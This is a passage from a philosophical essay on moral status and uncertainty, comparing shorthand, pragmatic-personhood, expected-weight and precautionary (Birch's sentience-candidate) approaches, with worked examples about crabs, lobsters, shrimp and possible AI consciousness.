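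Calling moral status shorthand is a good answer to the charge that the term is trivial, because shorthand isn't supposed to add anything. But the answer works better for the claim that crabs have moral status than for the claim that they have a status of 0.1. A being either meets the three conditions in DeGrazia's definition or doesn't, and a fraction does not abbreviate any of them. Anyone who treats the fraction as shorthand has to say what it stands for.

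*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* gives another reason to keep the term. It helps to explain how a being's moral properties relate to its non-moral ones. Ownership plays a similar part in the law. Someone can come to own a house by buying it, inheriting it or receiving it as a gift. An owner may live in the house, sell it or keep other people out. The concept of an owner lets us state all this in six rules, three about who becomes an owner and three about what owners may do. Without it, we would need nine rules to connect each way of getting a house with each permission. Moral status could likewise connect capacities such as sentience and rational agency with duties not to kill or hurt a being and to treat it fairly.

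This explanatory role makes moral status a property in an undemanding sense. Some philosophers think that every meaningful description picks out a property, so that being an owner and being an orphan are both properties. But a surveyor could inspect every brick of a house without finding its ownership, and the concept of ownership can organize the rules without naming anything extra in the house. An explanatory role of this kind is a reason to keep a word, but it does not show that there is a further fact, or that what the word describes comes in measurable amounts.

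Moral status could still be measurable even if it adds no further fact. The temperature of a gas is no further fact beyond the motion of its molecules, yet thermometers measure it. A single number is useful there because two gases at the same temperature won't heat each other when they touch, even if their molecules are different. For moral status to work like this, beings with the same status would have to have the same claims on us despite their different capacities, and one number would have to predict those claims, whether they concern killing, pain or interference.

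Something close to this holds for ordinary adult humans, and "full moral status" is a helpful name for the protection that most people think they share despite their different talents. The pattern is much less clear for other animals. DeGrazia and Millum give a dog's pain the same weight as a human's but don't give the dog equal rights. A status of 1 would therefore be right for the dog's pain but far too high for its rights, and no lower number would be right for both. The explanatory argument therefore supports a category of beings with full status better than it supports a scale that reaches down to crabs.

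The shorthand view can also explain why slave-owning societies were mistaken about the people they enslaved. Those people had the same interests in freedom, family and safety as everyone else, and so had the same claims. The slave owners' mistake was to deny those claims, and the view can explain this without an additional property called status.

### Personhood assigned for practical ends

That example is harder for another theory that denies that moral status is a property. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers on an entity, often to solve a practical problem. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship, hear a claim against it and sell it to pay the judgment, which is useful when the owner is abroad or can't be identified. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal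 person in 2017, in a settlement that recognized it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Neither arrangement depends on whether ships or rivers are conscious. Leibo and colleagues propose similar bundles for AI systems. If a system kept earning money to pay for its servers after its owner died, a court might need the power to seize its funds, but society would not have to give the system the right to vote.

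Leibo and colleagues apply the same account to moral personhood, which they think a community confers through its unwritten norms. This implies that enslaved people were not persons in any society that consistently refused to recognize them. They can still criticize such a society by appealing to other norms or to the harm it did. But they also reject any theory on which most people are immoral, and an abolitionist in a society where most people supported slavery might have needed such a theory. On the shorthand view, a being's interests can give others obligations whether or not anyone recognizes them.

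An assigned status also differs from an estimated weight. Suppose a government appoints a guardian who can sue on behalf of crabs, because this is a good way to regulate fishing. The policy might work well or badly, but no discovery about crabs' nerves could show that it was inaccurate. If scientists proved that crabs feel nothing, an analyst who had given crab pain a weight of 0.1 should reduce it to zero, but the guardian could stay as long as the policy worked. An assigned status need not even be meant to benefit its recipient. A ship has no interests, and the law treats it as a person for the sake of the people it harms.

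Practical reasons can also influence which criterion we choose, even though the facts determine who meets it. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) adopt John Rawls's political conception of a person as someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Part of its appeal is that citizens can accept it without first settling their disputes about consciousness. But a parliament could not give a being these capacities by passing a law. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system without sentience could in principle have both, though they think no current system does.

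### What a weight could still measure

If there is no separate fact about status, uncertainty about a being's status must be uncertainty about something else. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a case in which we can save either a human or a "post-human" with far greater cognitive abilities, and we don't know whether the post-human has a higher status. It argues that we should save the post-human, because saving either would be permissible if their status is equal, but saving the human would be wrong if the post-human's status is higher.

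On the shorthand view, we should instead ask whether the post-human has more to lose and whether greater cognitive abilities give us stronger reasons to save someone. The argument might still succeed, but it assumes that all else is equal, and these plainer questions make that assumption easier to examine. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, for instance, gives priority to the worst off, and he expects ordinary humans to be the worst off in a world shared with post-humans.

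The same translation works for a crab's expected weight. Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.2 that crabs are sentient and thinks a crab's pain would count half as much as a human's if they are. Her expected weight is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The shorthand view doesn't affect the 0.2, because sentience is a property in its own right, but she can no longer explain the 0.5 by saying that crabs have half as much status. She might mean that a typical injury would hurt a crab half as much as it would hurt a human, which research could in principle test. Or she might mean that a crab's pain gives half as strong a reason even when it is equally intense, which is a moral principle she would have to defend against Horta. If she accepts equal consideration, she should include any difference in intensity in her estimate of the pain's size. Her expected weight for pains of the same size is then her credence,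 0.2.

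## The view that uncertain beings should count by their expected weight

An analyst who accepts equal consideration but is unsure whether crabs are sentient has to decide how much to spend on them. She can give them less weight because of her doubt without believing that they have a lower moral status or deciding whether moral status is a further fact.

Chan (2011) made an early proposal of this kind in *Ethical Extensionism under Uncertainty of Sentience*. Ethical extensionists extend moral concern from humans to other beings, and usually draw at least one line between beings that have moral standing and beings that don't. Chan argues that every living organism has some chance of being sentient, however small. He thinks our uncertainty cannot justify excluding any organism, but that our duties should be weaker the less confident we are that it is sentient. Suppose someone is 99% confident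 that dogs are sentient, 30% that crabs are and 0.01% that oaks are. If she drew a line at 50%, she would owe a great deal to dogs and nothing to crabs or oaks. On Chan's view, she has duties regarding all three, but they are much weaker for crabs than for dogs, and almost negligible for oaks.

Chan distinguishes his proposal from giving doubtful organisms the benefit of the doubt, which he thinks leads to unjustified exclusions and dilutes our duties. Such a rule needs a line below which an organism gets no benefit, and it treats the crab the same as the dog if both are above that line.

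He concludes that we definitely have duties to non-human organisms, although many of these duties are minor, and sums this up as "From uncertainty rises certainty." This could mean that we owe something to the organisms themselves, or only that we have a duty to be careful with them because of what they might be. A driver who sees a bundle in the road that is probably a coat, but might be a child, has a duty to brake. She has that duty even if the bundle turns out to be a coat, though she never owed the coat anything. We could likewise have a duty to be careful with oaks even if they lack moral status, which on DeGrazia's definition would require them to have interests.

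### Three principles for a doubtful lobster

The philosopher Jeff Sebo turned the idea into an explicit rule in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), which compares three principles for treating beings that may or may not be sentient. The incautionary principle permits us to treat them as non-sentient. The precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient. The expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were.

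An invented case shows how the principles differ. A restaurant boils 1,000 live lobsters a year. If lobsters are sentient, each one suffers 2 units of pain, which the restaurant could prevent by stunning them first. Stunning would reduce the welfare of staff and customers by 500 units in total. Assume that a lobster's pain would count as much as an equal human pain, and that the restaurant should stun the lobsters if the pain it has to count is greater than this loss.

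| Principle | Pain to count if the credence in sentience is 0.2 | Must the restaurant stun? | Pain to count if the credence is 0.3 | Must the restaurant stun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| Precautionary | 2,000 | Yes | 2,000 | Yes |
| Expected value | 400 | No | 600 | Yes |

Only the expected value principle makes whether the restaurant has to stun lobsters depend on how likely they are to be sentient. Under that principle, the restaurant has to stun them once the credence that they are sentient rises above 0.25.

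Sebo concludes that the precautionary and expected value principles are both more plausible than the incautionary one. Even at a credence of 0.95, the incautionary principle would let the restaurant ignore the lobsters, since some uncertainty remains. Taken literally, it would also let us ignore other people, because nobody can be completely certain that anyone else has experiences. This is the problem of other minds, which gave the paper its title. The precautionary principle has the opposite difficulty, because it would require us to treat bacteria as sentient if Chan is right that every organism might be.

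Defenders of either principle can avoid these results, but they need a cutoff for how much uncertainty triggers the principle. The expected value principle doesn't need one, because a tiny credence produces a tiny weight.

The view also takes account of two kinds of error. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo describes the risk of treating a subject as an object and of treating an object as a subject, and he considers the first error worse. In a 2023 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained that treating an object well only does harm if it takes something away from real subjects. In the lobster case, for example, failing to stun lobsters causes a net loss of 1,500 units if they are sentient, while stunning them wastes 500 if they are not. At a credence of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 1,500, or 300, from not stunning them and 0.8 × 500, or 400, from stunning them. The restaurant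 should therefore not stun the lobsters, because stunning them is four times as likely to be a mistake and that mistake would be only a third as bad.

Sebo (2018) also concludes that if we accept either the precautionary or the expected value principle, we should treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. He adds that morality would then be more demanding than we thought, and that we would more often be clueless about which of our actions is best, because they could affect many more beings in ways we can't predict.

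### How a credence becomes a multiplier

The expected value principle tells us to multiply two numbers, and the reason comes from the definition of expected value. Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, written for Rethink Priorities, gives the expected value of an act that affects a species as:

EV = (probability that the species is sentient × value of the act if it is) + (probability that it is not × value of the act if it is not)

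Take an act that affects one animal and nobody else. Let p be the credence that the animal is sentient, w its conditional weight (how much its interests would count if it were sentient), and u the size of the benefit it would get. If the animal is sentient, the act has a value of w × u. If it isn't, the animal has no interests and the act has a value of 0. The expected value is therefore

p × (w × u) + (1 − p) × 0 = (p × w) × u.

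The animal's expected weight is p × w. It multiplies the benefit just as a degree of moral status would.

Most acts affect more than one being, so we also assume that value adds up across beings. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so we can multiply each being's benefit by its expected weight and add the results. If one shrimp is sentient, others of its species presumably are too, but this dependence doesn't change the expected total.

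Finally, we assume that the chooser is risk-neutral, meaning that she ranks options only by their expected value. She can then compare options using only the expected weights and the sizes of the benefits.

Clatterbuck's own example can be used to check this. One program would help 100 million farmed shrimp, raising the value of each shrimp's life from −0.01 to 0. Another, at a similar cost, would help 1,000 humans, raising the value of each life from 10 to 50. The probability that shrimp are sentient is 0.1. Clatterbuck works out the value of each option in both possible worlds and gets an expected value of 10,000 for helping the shrimp, −50,000 for helping the humans and −90,000 for doing nothing. So helping the shrimp is 100,000 better than doing nothing, and helping the humans is 40,000 better. Expected weights give the same answers more quickly:

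- Shrimp: 0.1 × 100,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000
- Humans: 1 × 1,000 × 40 = 40,000

The calculation gives equal pains equal weight, as a unitarian would. Clatterbuck also considers someone who thinks that human welfare counts ten times as much as shrimp welfare. On this view, shrimp have a conditional weight of 0.1 and an expected weight of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The benefit to the shrimp is then worth only 10,000, and the program for humans is better. Unitarians and defenders of hierarchy can therefore both use the formula, with different values of w. Clatterbuck sides with the unitarians, partly because it is hard to see what could make the right ratio ten rather than two or a hundred.

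The result assumes that value can be added up across individuals, which some moral theories don't allow. On the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, as Clatterbuck describes it, justice requires every individual to reach a threshold level of various capacities, and benefits to one individual or species can't make up for losses to another. Someone who holds that theory can still assign a probability to shrimp being sentient, but she doesn't calculate a total in which that probability could weight the shrimp's interests.

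Counting beings by their expected weight also makes a substantial assumption about risk. If shrimp are either all sentient or all non-sentient, the shrimp program has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. If instead each shrimp had its own independent 10% chance of being sentient, the program would almost certainly help about 10 million sentient shrimp. Each shrimp's expected weight is 0.1 in both cases, so a risk-neutral donor has no reason to prefer one case to the other, but a donor who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good would prefer the second.

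### When the theory of status is uncertain too

So far, the only uncertainty has been about whether a being is sentient. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo points out that we should also be uncertain about what it takes to have moral standing. He believes only sentient beings have it, but he thinks he should still give other living things some consideration because he might be wrong. In one example, someone is 90% confident in a moral theory that permits a killing and 10% confident in one that forbids it. Sebo thinks it would be wrong for her to go ahead as if the first theory were certain. He leaves open how she should take the second theory into account, and mentions a compromise between the theories as an alternative to combining them.

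One way to combine them is to extend the formula. For each theory, we multiply our credence in the theory by the chance that the being has the theory's status property and by the weight the being would have on that theory. We then add the results to get the expected weight. In the invented figures below, a human's interests have a weight of 1 on every theory.

| Theory | Credence in the theory | Chance that the being qualifies | Conditional weight | Contribution |
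|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience gives moral status | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| Agency gives moral status | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| A theory that excludes the being | 0.1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Expected weight | | | | 0.0368 |

About 95% of the total comes from the sentience theory. The being is much more likely to be an agent than to be sentient, but agency contributes little, because the analyst has less confidence in the agency theory and the being would have a lower weight under that theory.

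Evidence about the being and arguments about the theories can both change the expected weight. If scientists proved that the being was sentient, and nothing else changed, the weight would rise to 0.0718. If they proved that it wasn't, the weight would fall to 0.0018. If the analyst instead became certain that the agency theory was true because of a philosophical argument, the weight would be 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, even though she had learned nothing new about the being.

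Adding weights across theories creates two problems that don't arise with a single theory. First, different interests can matter on different theories. An agent without feelings can have its goals frustrated, but it can't be in pain. Suppose an act would spare the being a frustration of size 100 that matters only on the agency theory. The expected value is 0.0018 × 100, or 0.18. If the analyst used the total weight of 0.0368, she would get 3.68, about 20 times too high. A single multiplier works only if the same amount is at stake for the being on every theory that gives it any weight.

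The other problem is that the table uses the value of a human's interests as the unit for measuring the being's, which assumes that the theories agree about that value. But human interests might be ten times as valuable if the agency theory is true as they are on the other theories. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls choosing a consistent unit "the heart of the problem" and makes the general point that assigning larger values in one possible world has much the same effect as making that world more probable.

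If everything on the agency theory is worth ten times as much, the expected value of the being's interests is 0.035 + 0.018 = 0.053, and that of a human's is 0.7 + 2 + 0.1 = 2.8. The being's expected weight relative to a human's is then 0.053 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.019. That is roughly half of 0.0368, although the figures in the first three columns of numbers are the same.

### Who counts, and who counts for more

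Sebo's best-known claim is more modest than this formula. *The Moral Circle* (2025) argues that if a being has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering, we should give it at least some consideration in decisions that affect it. This claim is about which beings we should consider, not how much they should count. Sebo explains in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024) that people who accept it can still disagree about whether a being with a one in a million chance of mattering deserves any consideration, and about whether beings that are more likely to matter deserve more consideration.

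Someone who thinks strength of duty should not reflect probability could follow the precautionary principle, and give a being with a one in a thousand chance of mattering the same consideration as one that certainly matters. Chan, by contrast, thinks strength of duty should reflect probability, and he sets no minimum probability for a being to count.

A view can also combine expected weights with a threshold, but the threshold then has odd effects on large groups. Suppose the threshold is a 0.001 chance of mattering. A billion beings with exactly that chance and a conditional weight of 1 would together count as much as a million humans, but they would count for nothing if their chance fell to 0.0009.

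In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Sebo calls his threshold of one in a thousand semi-arbitrary, because any line would be somewhat arbitrary. He chose a high threshold to persuade skeptics. According to Sebo, some people who work on the ethics of risk would consider every risk above zero, and others set the threshold somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 quadrillion. Birch, by contrast, argues for precautions without naming a probability.

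The main argument for the scope claim is that we already take small risks seriously. Sebo's example is drunk driving, which is wrong even if a given trip has only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone. A critic might object that other road users definitely matter, whereas a lobster might not, but drunken trips are wrong even though most of them have no victim either. A stronger objection is that the risks add up differently. A thousand such trips would kill about one person on average, whereas a thousand lobsters with a one in a thousand chance of sentience would probably include either a thousand victims or none. The critic would still have to explain why we may ignore a small chance of a thousand victims but not a much larger chance of one or two.

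Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long apply the scope claim to artificial intelligence. They argue that we have a duty to consider beings with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030, and that we should therefore give those systems some moral consideration by then. They use consciousness as a proxy for moral standing and set the threshold for a non-negligible chance at one in a thousand.

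To defend the claim about AI, Sebo and Long go through about a dozen conditions that scientists and philosophers have proposed for consciousness, and ask how likely each is to be necessary and how likely AI systems are to meet it. One proposal is that consciousness requires biological functions that current computer hardware can't perform, and they think this is at best as likely as not to be true. Anyone who gives that proposal a 50% chance can stay below the threshold only by thinking that, if the proposal is false, the chance that any of these AI systems is conscious is less than one in 500. Sebo and Long think that nobody knows enough about consciousness to be that confident.

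Their conclusion has few immediate consequences for how to treat an AI system. It doesn't show that the system is conscious, what would be good for it, or that every act toward it deserves attention. If a system has a one in 40 chance of mattering, and an act has a one in 40 chance of harming it if it does matter, the chance of a morally significant harm is one in 1,600. Someone who ignores risks below one in a thousand could ignore this one but would still have to consider the system in other decisions.

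In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo goes further than he does in *The Moral Circle* and favors giving priority to beings that are more likely to matter, other things being equal. In the podcast interview, he gave the example of a burning house with an ordinary lobster at one end, a lobster made of silicon chips at the other, and time to save only one. Both might be sentient, but Sebo would save the ordinary lobster because it is at least slightly more likely to be.

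This is a weaker principle than multiplying by a probability. It breaks ties, but it doesn't determine how much more must be at stake for the silicon lobster before we should save it instead. If we gave the ordinary lobster a 0.6 chance of sentience and the silicon one a 0.2 chance, then under the expected value principle we should save four silicon lobsters over one ordinary one, assuming each had as much to lose. Someone who uses probability only to break ties could accept or reject that conclusion.

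### From guiding a choice to describing the being

An expected weight can be understood as merely a tool for making choices or as a claim about how much the being matters. The derivation supports only the first reading, because it shows which option has the highest expected value given the chooser's credences.

Some of Sebo's wording suggests more than that. In a passage that Clatterbuck quotes, he says we are morally required to treat the product of the multiplication as "the amount of moral value that [uncertain beings] actually have," which Clatterbuck calls a strong version of the view. The abstract of his 2018 paper instead refers to the value that beings "would have if they were" sentient, which is a conditional weight.

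The word "treat" is important here. Suppose a sealed box has an even chance of containing $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral buyer should treat it as if it contained $50 and refuse to pay more than that, even though she knows it doesn't contain $50. In the same way, we could treat a lobster as having a fifth of a human's moral value when we compare options, while knowing that its actual value is something else. Without the word "treat," the sentence would mean that the lobster really has a fifth of a human's value, which doesn't follow from the calculation.

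The being in the table shows the difference. If the sentience theory is true, its interests have a weight of 0.1 or 0. If the agency theory is true, their weight is 0.01 or 0, and if the third theory is true, it is 0. The analyst is therefore certain that the being's actual weight is not 0.0368. She can still use that figure to make decisions, but she can't also believe that it measures how much the being matters, unless she adds a theory on which moral value depends on people's beliefs or evidence.

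The phrase "partial moral status" can lead to the same mistake. Sebo concludes that we should treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. A reader who remembers only that phrase might think he agrees with Kagan that some beings have a lower status than others. Clatterbuck avoids this confusion when discussing donors who want to be confident that their help will achieve something. Such donors may favor humans over shrimp, but this is because shrimp are less likely to be sentient, not because the donors think sentient shrimp would matter less.

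In an online exchange about AI welfare, a commenter went further and suggested to Sebo that people should stop asking whether an AI system is sentient and instead ask for its "expected welfare range." This is the average of the welfare ranges the system might have, weighted by their probabilities. If a system has a 10% chance of being sentient, and would have a tenth of a human's welfare range if it were, its expected welfare range is 0.01 of a human's.

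This question is useful for someone dividing a budget. Nobody can currently settle how much to spend by answering whether a system is sentient, and a yes or no would not show how much a sentient system could suffer. But the new question still depends on the old one, because calculating the expected range requires a probability that the system is sentient.

The commenter then reasoned that every system has an expected welfare range above zero, because a welfare range can't be negative and we can't be completely certain that it is zero. If being sentient means having a positive expected welfare range, the commenter concluded, AI systems are already sentient and the only question is how much. The same reasoning would make a pocket calculator sentient if anyone had the slightest doubt that its welfare range is zero. Calling a system sentient would then describe someone's uncertainty about it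 rather than what goes on inside it.

Sebo agreed that comparing the welfare of different kinds of beings is important. He added that even if every system might have welfare, we might not have to give weight to extremely low risks. That reply limits which systems we have to consider, but it does not challenge the new definition of sentience.

Expected welfare ranges also depend heavily on how much weight an analyst gives each model of welfare. In a forum discussion of *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point*, one participant considered the argument that an animal's expected range will be at least 1% of a human's if one plausible model with a 10% weight predicts a range 10% of a human's. The participant worried that such weights are close to arbitrary. An analyst could lower that model's weight from 10% to 0.1% without learning anything about the animal, and the model's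 contribution would fall from 1% of a human's range to 0.01%.

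## The view that thresholds and precautions should replace weights

If an analyst can cut an animal's weight by a factor of a hundred without learning anything about the animal, they may wonder whether to use a weight at all. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) offers a way to make decisions about animals, unresponsive patients, fetuses and AI systems without weights. He doesn't expect scientists to settle soon which of these are sentient, so he wants a procedure that people can accept while they still disagree.

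For the first step of the procedure, Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking whether a being is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither" instead of whether it is sentient.

### Sentience candidates

A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. First, it must show a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. It doesn't have to show that the being is probably sentient, but failing to rule sentience out isn't enough. Second, there must be enough evidence to identify what might harm the being and to design and assess precautions. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026), a review of Birch's book and two others, illustrates the second condition with an omnipotent God, who would not be a candidate because we have little idea what could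 put God's welfare at risk.

An investigation priority is a being that does not meet these conditions but could plausibly qualify as a candidate after further research, and that human activity affects in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch recommends urgently gathering evidence about these beings instead of guessing at what might help them.

To decide which possibilities are realistic, Birch arranges theories of sentience by how many animals they include. The narrowest theory he takes seriously requires brain mechanisms found only in primates. The broadest requires only a midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex in insects. Scientists must agree that each theory has enough evidence behind it to matter for policy, but they can disagree about which one is right. Birch excludes the view that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily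 lose their language after a brain injury can often describe later what they experienced without it. He also excludes the view that a spinal cord alone is enough.

On this basis, Birch counts all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, lobsters and adult insects as candidates. He classes spiders, snails, insect larvae and the shrimp family that includes the most important farmed species as investigation priorities. A human fetus is a candidate from the start of the second trimester, although Birch thinks the ethics of abortion depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy.

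Being a candidate doesn't come in degrees. A dog and a bee are both candidates, even though the evidence for dogs is much stronger, and the label doesn't indicate how much either matters. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Birch has a clear standard for deciding what counts as a candidate. For example, Birch dismisses plant sentience as speculation, but some scientists think there is evidence for it, and one could also call the midbrain theories speculative. Birch describes his decision to include adult insects as a judgment call that other expert panels could disagree with.

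### From a candidate to a decision

Birch's first framework principle is a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if nobody could reasonably defend the activity that causes it, or if the people responsible fail to take proportionate precautions. The second principle extends this duty to doubtful cases by holding that it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate.

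A cook who believes that crabs feel nothing therefore still has to consider stunning them before boiling them. But she doesn't have to treat them in every respect as if they were sentient, as she would on the precautionary principle that Sebo discusses. A proportionate response could even be to do nothing. For example, if researchers found good evidence of sentience in dust mites, we might conclude that no reasonable measure would help them.

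Birch proposes four tests of whether a measure is proportionate, which he calls the PARC tests after their initials. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical proposal to require restaurants to stun lobsters before boiling them.

| Test | Question | Stunning lobsters |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Could the measure be acceptable, given human rights and our shared values? | Probably, since it violates nobody's basic rights |
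| Adequacy | Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option? | This depends on how reliably stunning works |
| Reasonable necessity | Does it avoid costs beyond those needed for an adequate response? | Yes, if no cheaper method works as well; a ban on eating lobsters might fail |
| Consistency | Does it fit with how we treat other risks, or can we justify the difference? | Exempting crabs would need a good reason |

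A third framework principle requires decisions about what is proportionate to be informed, inclusive and democratic, and Birch suggests using citizens' panels to make them. A panel would have at least 150 members, chosen at random to represent the population, and would split into groups of 10 to 25 for discussion. Scientists would decide whether an animal is a sentience candidate and estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk. The panel members would decide how much risk is acceptable and which costs are justified, and elected politicians could accept or reject their recommendations.

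Birch wants to prevent what he calls the tyranny of expert values. In March 2020, scientific advisers urged the UK government to close schools because hospitals might run out of intensive care beds. Their advice assumed that the harm to patients outweighed the harm to children. Birch objects that a small group made this trade-off using its own values, though he doesn't say the advice was wrong. A scientist who told ministers to count a crab as a tenth of a human could also make a trade-off using their own values without anyone noticing, because the figure would look like a finding about crabs.

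### Why Birch sets no weight and no cutoff

Some economists want governments to compare all policies in terms of years of life adjusted for well-being, or WELLBYs. Birch asks whether a dog's WELLBY would be worth the same as a human's, or seven times as much. He thinks we have too little reason to prefer any one of the many possible conversion rules. Researchers usually measure human well-being with questionnaires, which animals can't fill in. Even a perfect measure of pleasure and pain wouldn't settle the question, because many people reasonably deny that pleasure and pain are all that matters for policy.

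He rejects a fixed probability cutoff for similar reasons. Any single cutoff would be arbitrary and would ignore the details of each case, and people disagree about the probabilities. He does want experts to use words such as "unlikely" in a standard way, but he thinks a scale used in the UK government sets the minimum probability for a "realistic possibility" too high, at 40%.

Setting the threshold at a "realistic" possibility avoids false precision, but it can obscure what people disagree about. Two people who disagree about whether a possibility is realistic may have different credences, or the same credence and different standards. If they disagreed instead about whether crabs pass a one-in-a-thousand threshold, they would know that their credences differ.

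A panel's decisions can also imply a weight that no member proposed. In the earlier restaurant example, stunning 1,000 lobsters would prevent 2,000 units of pain if lobsters are sentient and would leave people 500 units worse off. Suppose a panel requires stunning but rejects a different method that would prevent the same pain and leave people 1,500 units worse off. A risk-neutral analyst would make both choices only if her expected weight for lobsters were between 0.25 and 0.75. The members needn't believe that any number in that range is correct, and some may have voted for stunning because they think boiling animals alive is cruel. Their next decision might not fit the range. Birch's consistency test would require them to explain a difference in treatment, though not necessarily with a number.

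### Octopuses, crabs and lobsters in UK law

Experts and ministers in the UK have already made one decision of this kind, without a citizens' panel. After the UK left the European Union, the government promised a law requiring ministers to consider how their decisions affect animal welfare. The first draft covered only vertebrates. Animal welfare organizations objected, and the government asked a team led by Birch to review the evidence on two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps).

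The team examined more than 300 studies and rated its confidence that various kinds of animal met each of eight criteria, such as learning from harmful events and valuing painkillers when injured. In one experiment, Robyn Crook let pygmy octopuses choose among three chambers with different wall patterns. She then injected them with acid in a chamber they had preferred, and gave them a local anesthetic in another. Afterward they avoided the first chamber and preferred the second. The acid also made them scrape at their skin, and the anesthetic stopped this. Their change of preference suggests that they evaluate places by what has happened there. If they had merely learned to link the wall pattern with the acid, seeing the pattern should have made them scrape, but instead they avoided the chamber.

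Researchers in Bordeaux found something similar to anxiety in crayfish. Crayfish stressed by electric fields became less willing to enter the brightly lit arms of a maze. An anti-anxiety drug designed for humans made them willing again.

Birch's team recommended that animal welfare law cover all cephalopods and decapods. The government added them to its bill, which became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The evidence varied a great deal within these groups and was strongest for octopuses, but all of them were included. Nobody had to decide how much a crab matters compared with a human or a dog.

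The Act covers some animals that Birch's book doesn't count as candidates, such as penaeid shrimps, the family that includes the main farmed species. The review reported high confidence on only one of the eight criteria for these shrimps, and the book lists them as an investigation priority. A legal category has to be simple enough to use, so its boundary may not match the evidence.

Deciding which animals to consider doesn't settle how much to do for them. A minister who has to consider crabs when approving a new port still has to judge how much extra cost their welfare justifies. In his book, Birch proposes a ban on boiling sentience candidates alive without stunning them, but he offers this separately, for public debate. The UK case therefore shows that a government can decide which animals to consider without using a multiplier, but not that it can compare their interests with those of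 people without one.

### How precaution differs from expected value

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call a choice precautionary only when it gives up expected value to avoid a bad outcome, though people often use the word for any action against an unlikely harm. Suppose someone can pay 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Her expected loss is 10, so ordinary expected value reasoning is enough to justify paying. If she instead pays 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, she pays twice her expected loss of 5, and justifying that choice requires a precautionary principle in the strict sense.

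Birch may not need a principle of this kind. His book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when an inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Medical staff assumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her treatment to her. She later reported that having her airway cleared was so painful and frightening that she tried to hold her breath. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that expected value is enough to explain why she should have been sedated, since even a small chance of such suffering outweighs the cost of a sedative. They accept that a precautionary principle might be needed if nobody could even roughly estimate the probabilities or the harms.

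A weight can also include precaution. The person who gives up 10 units to avoid the 1% chance acts like a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance is 2%. Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.1 that crabs are sentient and believes in equal consideration, so her expected weight for crabs is 0.1. If she is willing to give up as much as twice the expected harm to protect them, she will choose as if the weight were 0.2. Her credence and her view of how much crabs matter haven't changed. The extra 0.1 reflects her attitude to risk, so it would be a mistake to treat the 0.2 as a measurement of crabs.

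### Which error to avoid

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's main objection is that we can't tell which policy is cautious until we say which error we most want to avoid. Suppose there is some evidence that fish feel pain when caught. If we most want to avoid hurting fish, the cautious policy is to restrict fishing. If we most want to avoid harming the people who catch and eat fish, or limiting their freedom, the cautious policy is to allow fishing until the evidence is stronger.

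Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find a precautionary principle of the second kind in John Stuart Mill, who thought that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Mill didn't want speculative harms to count, since almost any group could then claim that other people's behavior harms it. In effect, he put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict liberty, whereas Birch puts it on those who want to do something that might hurt a sentience candidate. They see no reason why either principle should always take priority.

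Birch could reply that he does say which error to avoid. Like Sebo, he thinks that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing is usually the worse mistake, and he adds that the harm from the opposite mistake is easier to control. He also says that he isn't applying a general precautionary principle, so he doesn't have to explain why caution should favor animals in every dispute. His tests also cover effects on people, since a measure that restricts their freedom more than necessary fails the third test, and one that creates a serious new risk may fail the fourth. When both action and inaction are dangerous, he recommends looking for a response proportionate to both risks and, if there isn't one, making a value judgment about which is worse.

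The reply is convincing for stunning crabs, which costs little and may prevent great pain. It is weaker when the precaution would do serious harm, as closing the only fishery in a poor coastal town would. Birch says only that the harm from treating non-sentient beings as sentient is "often" less serious, and the town could be an exception. In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), the philosopher Żuradzki asks Birch to justify prioritizing the avoidance of missed sentience in a way that better reflects differences between domains, and to distinguish more clearly between competing forms of risk aversion.

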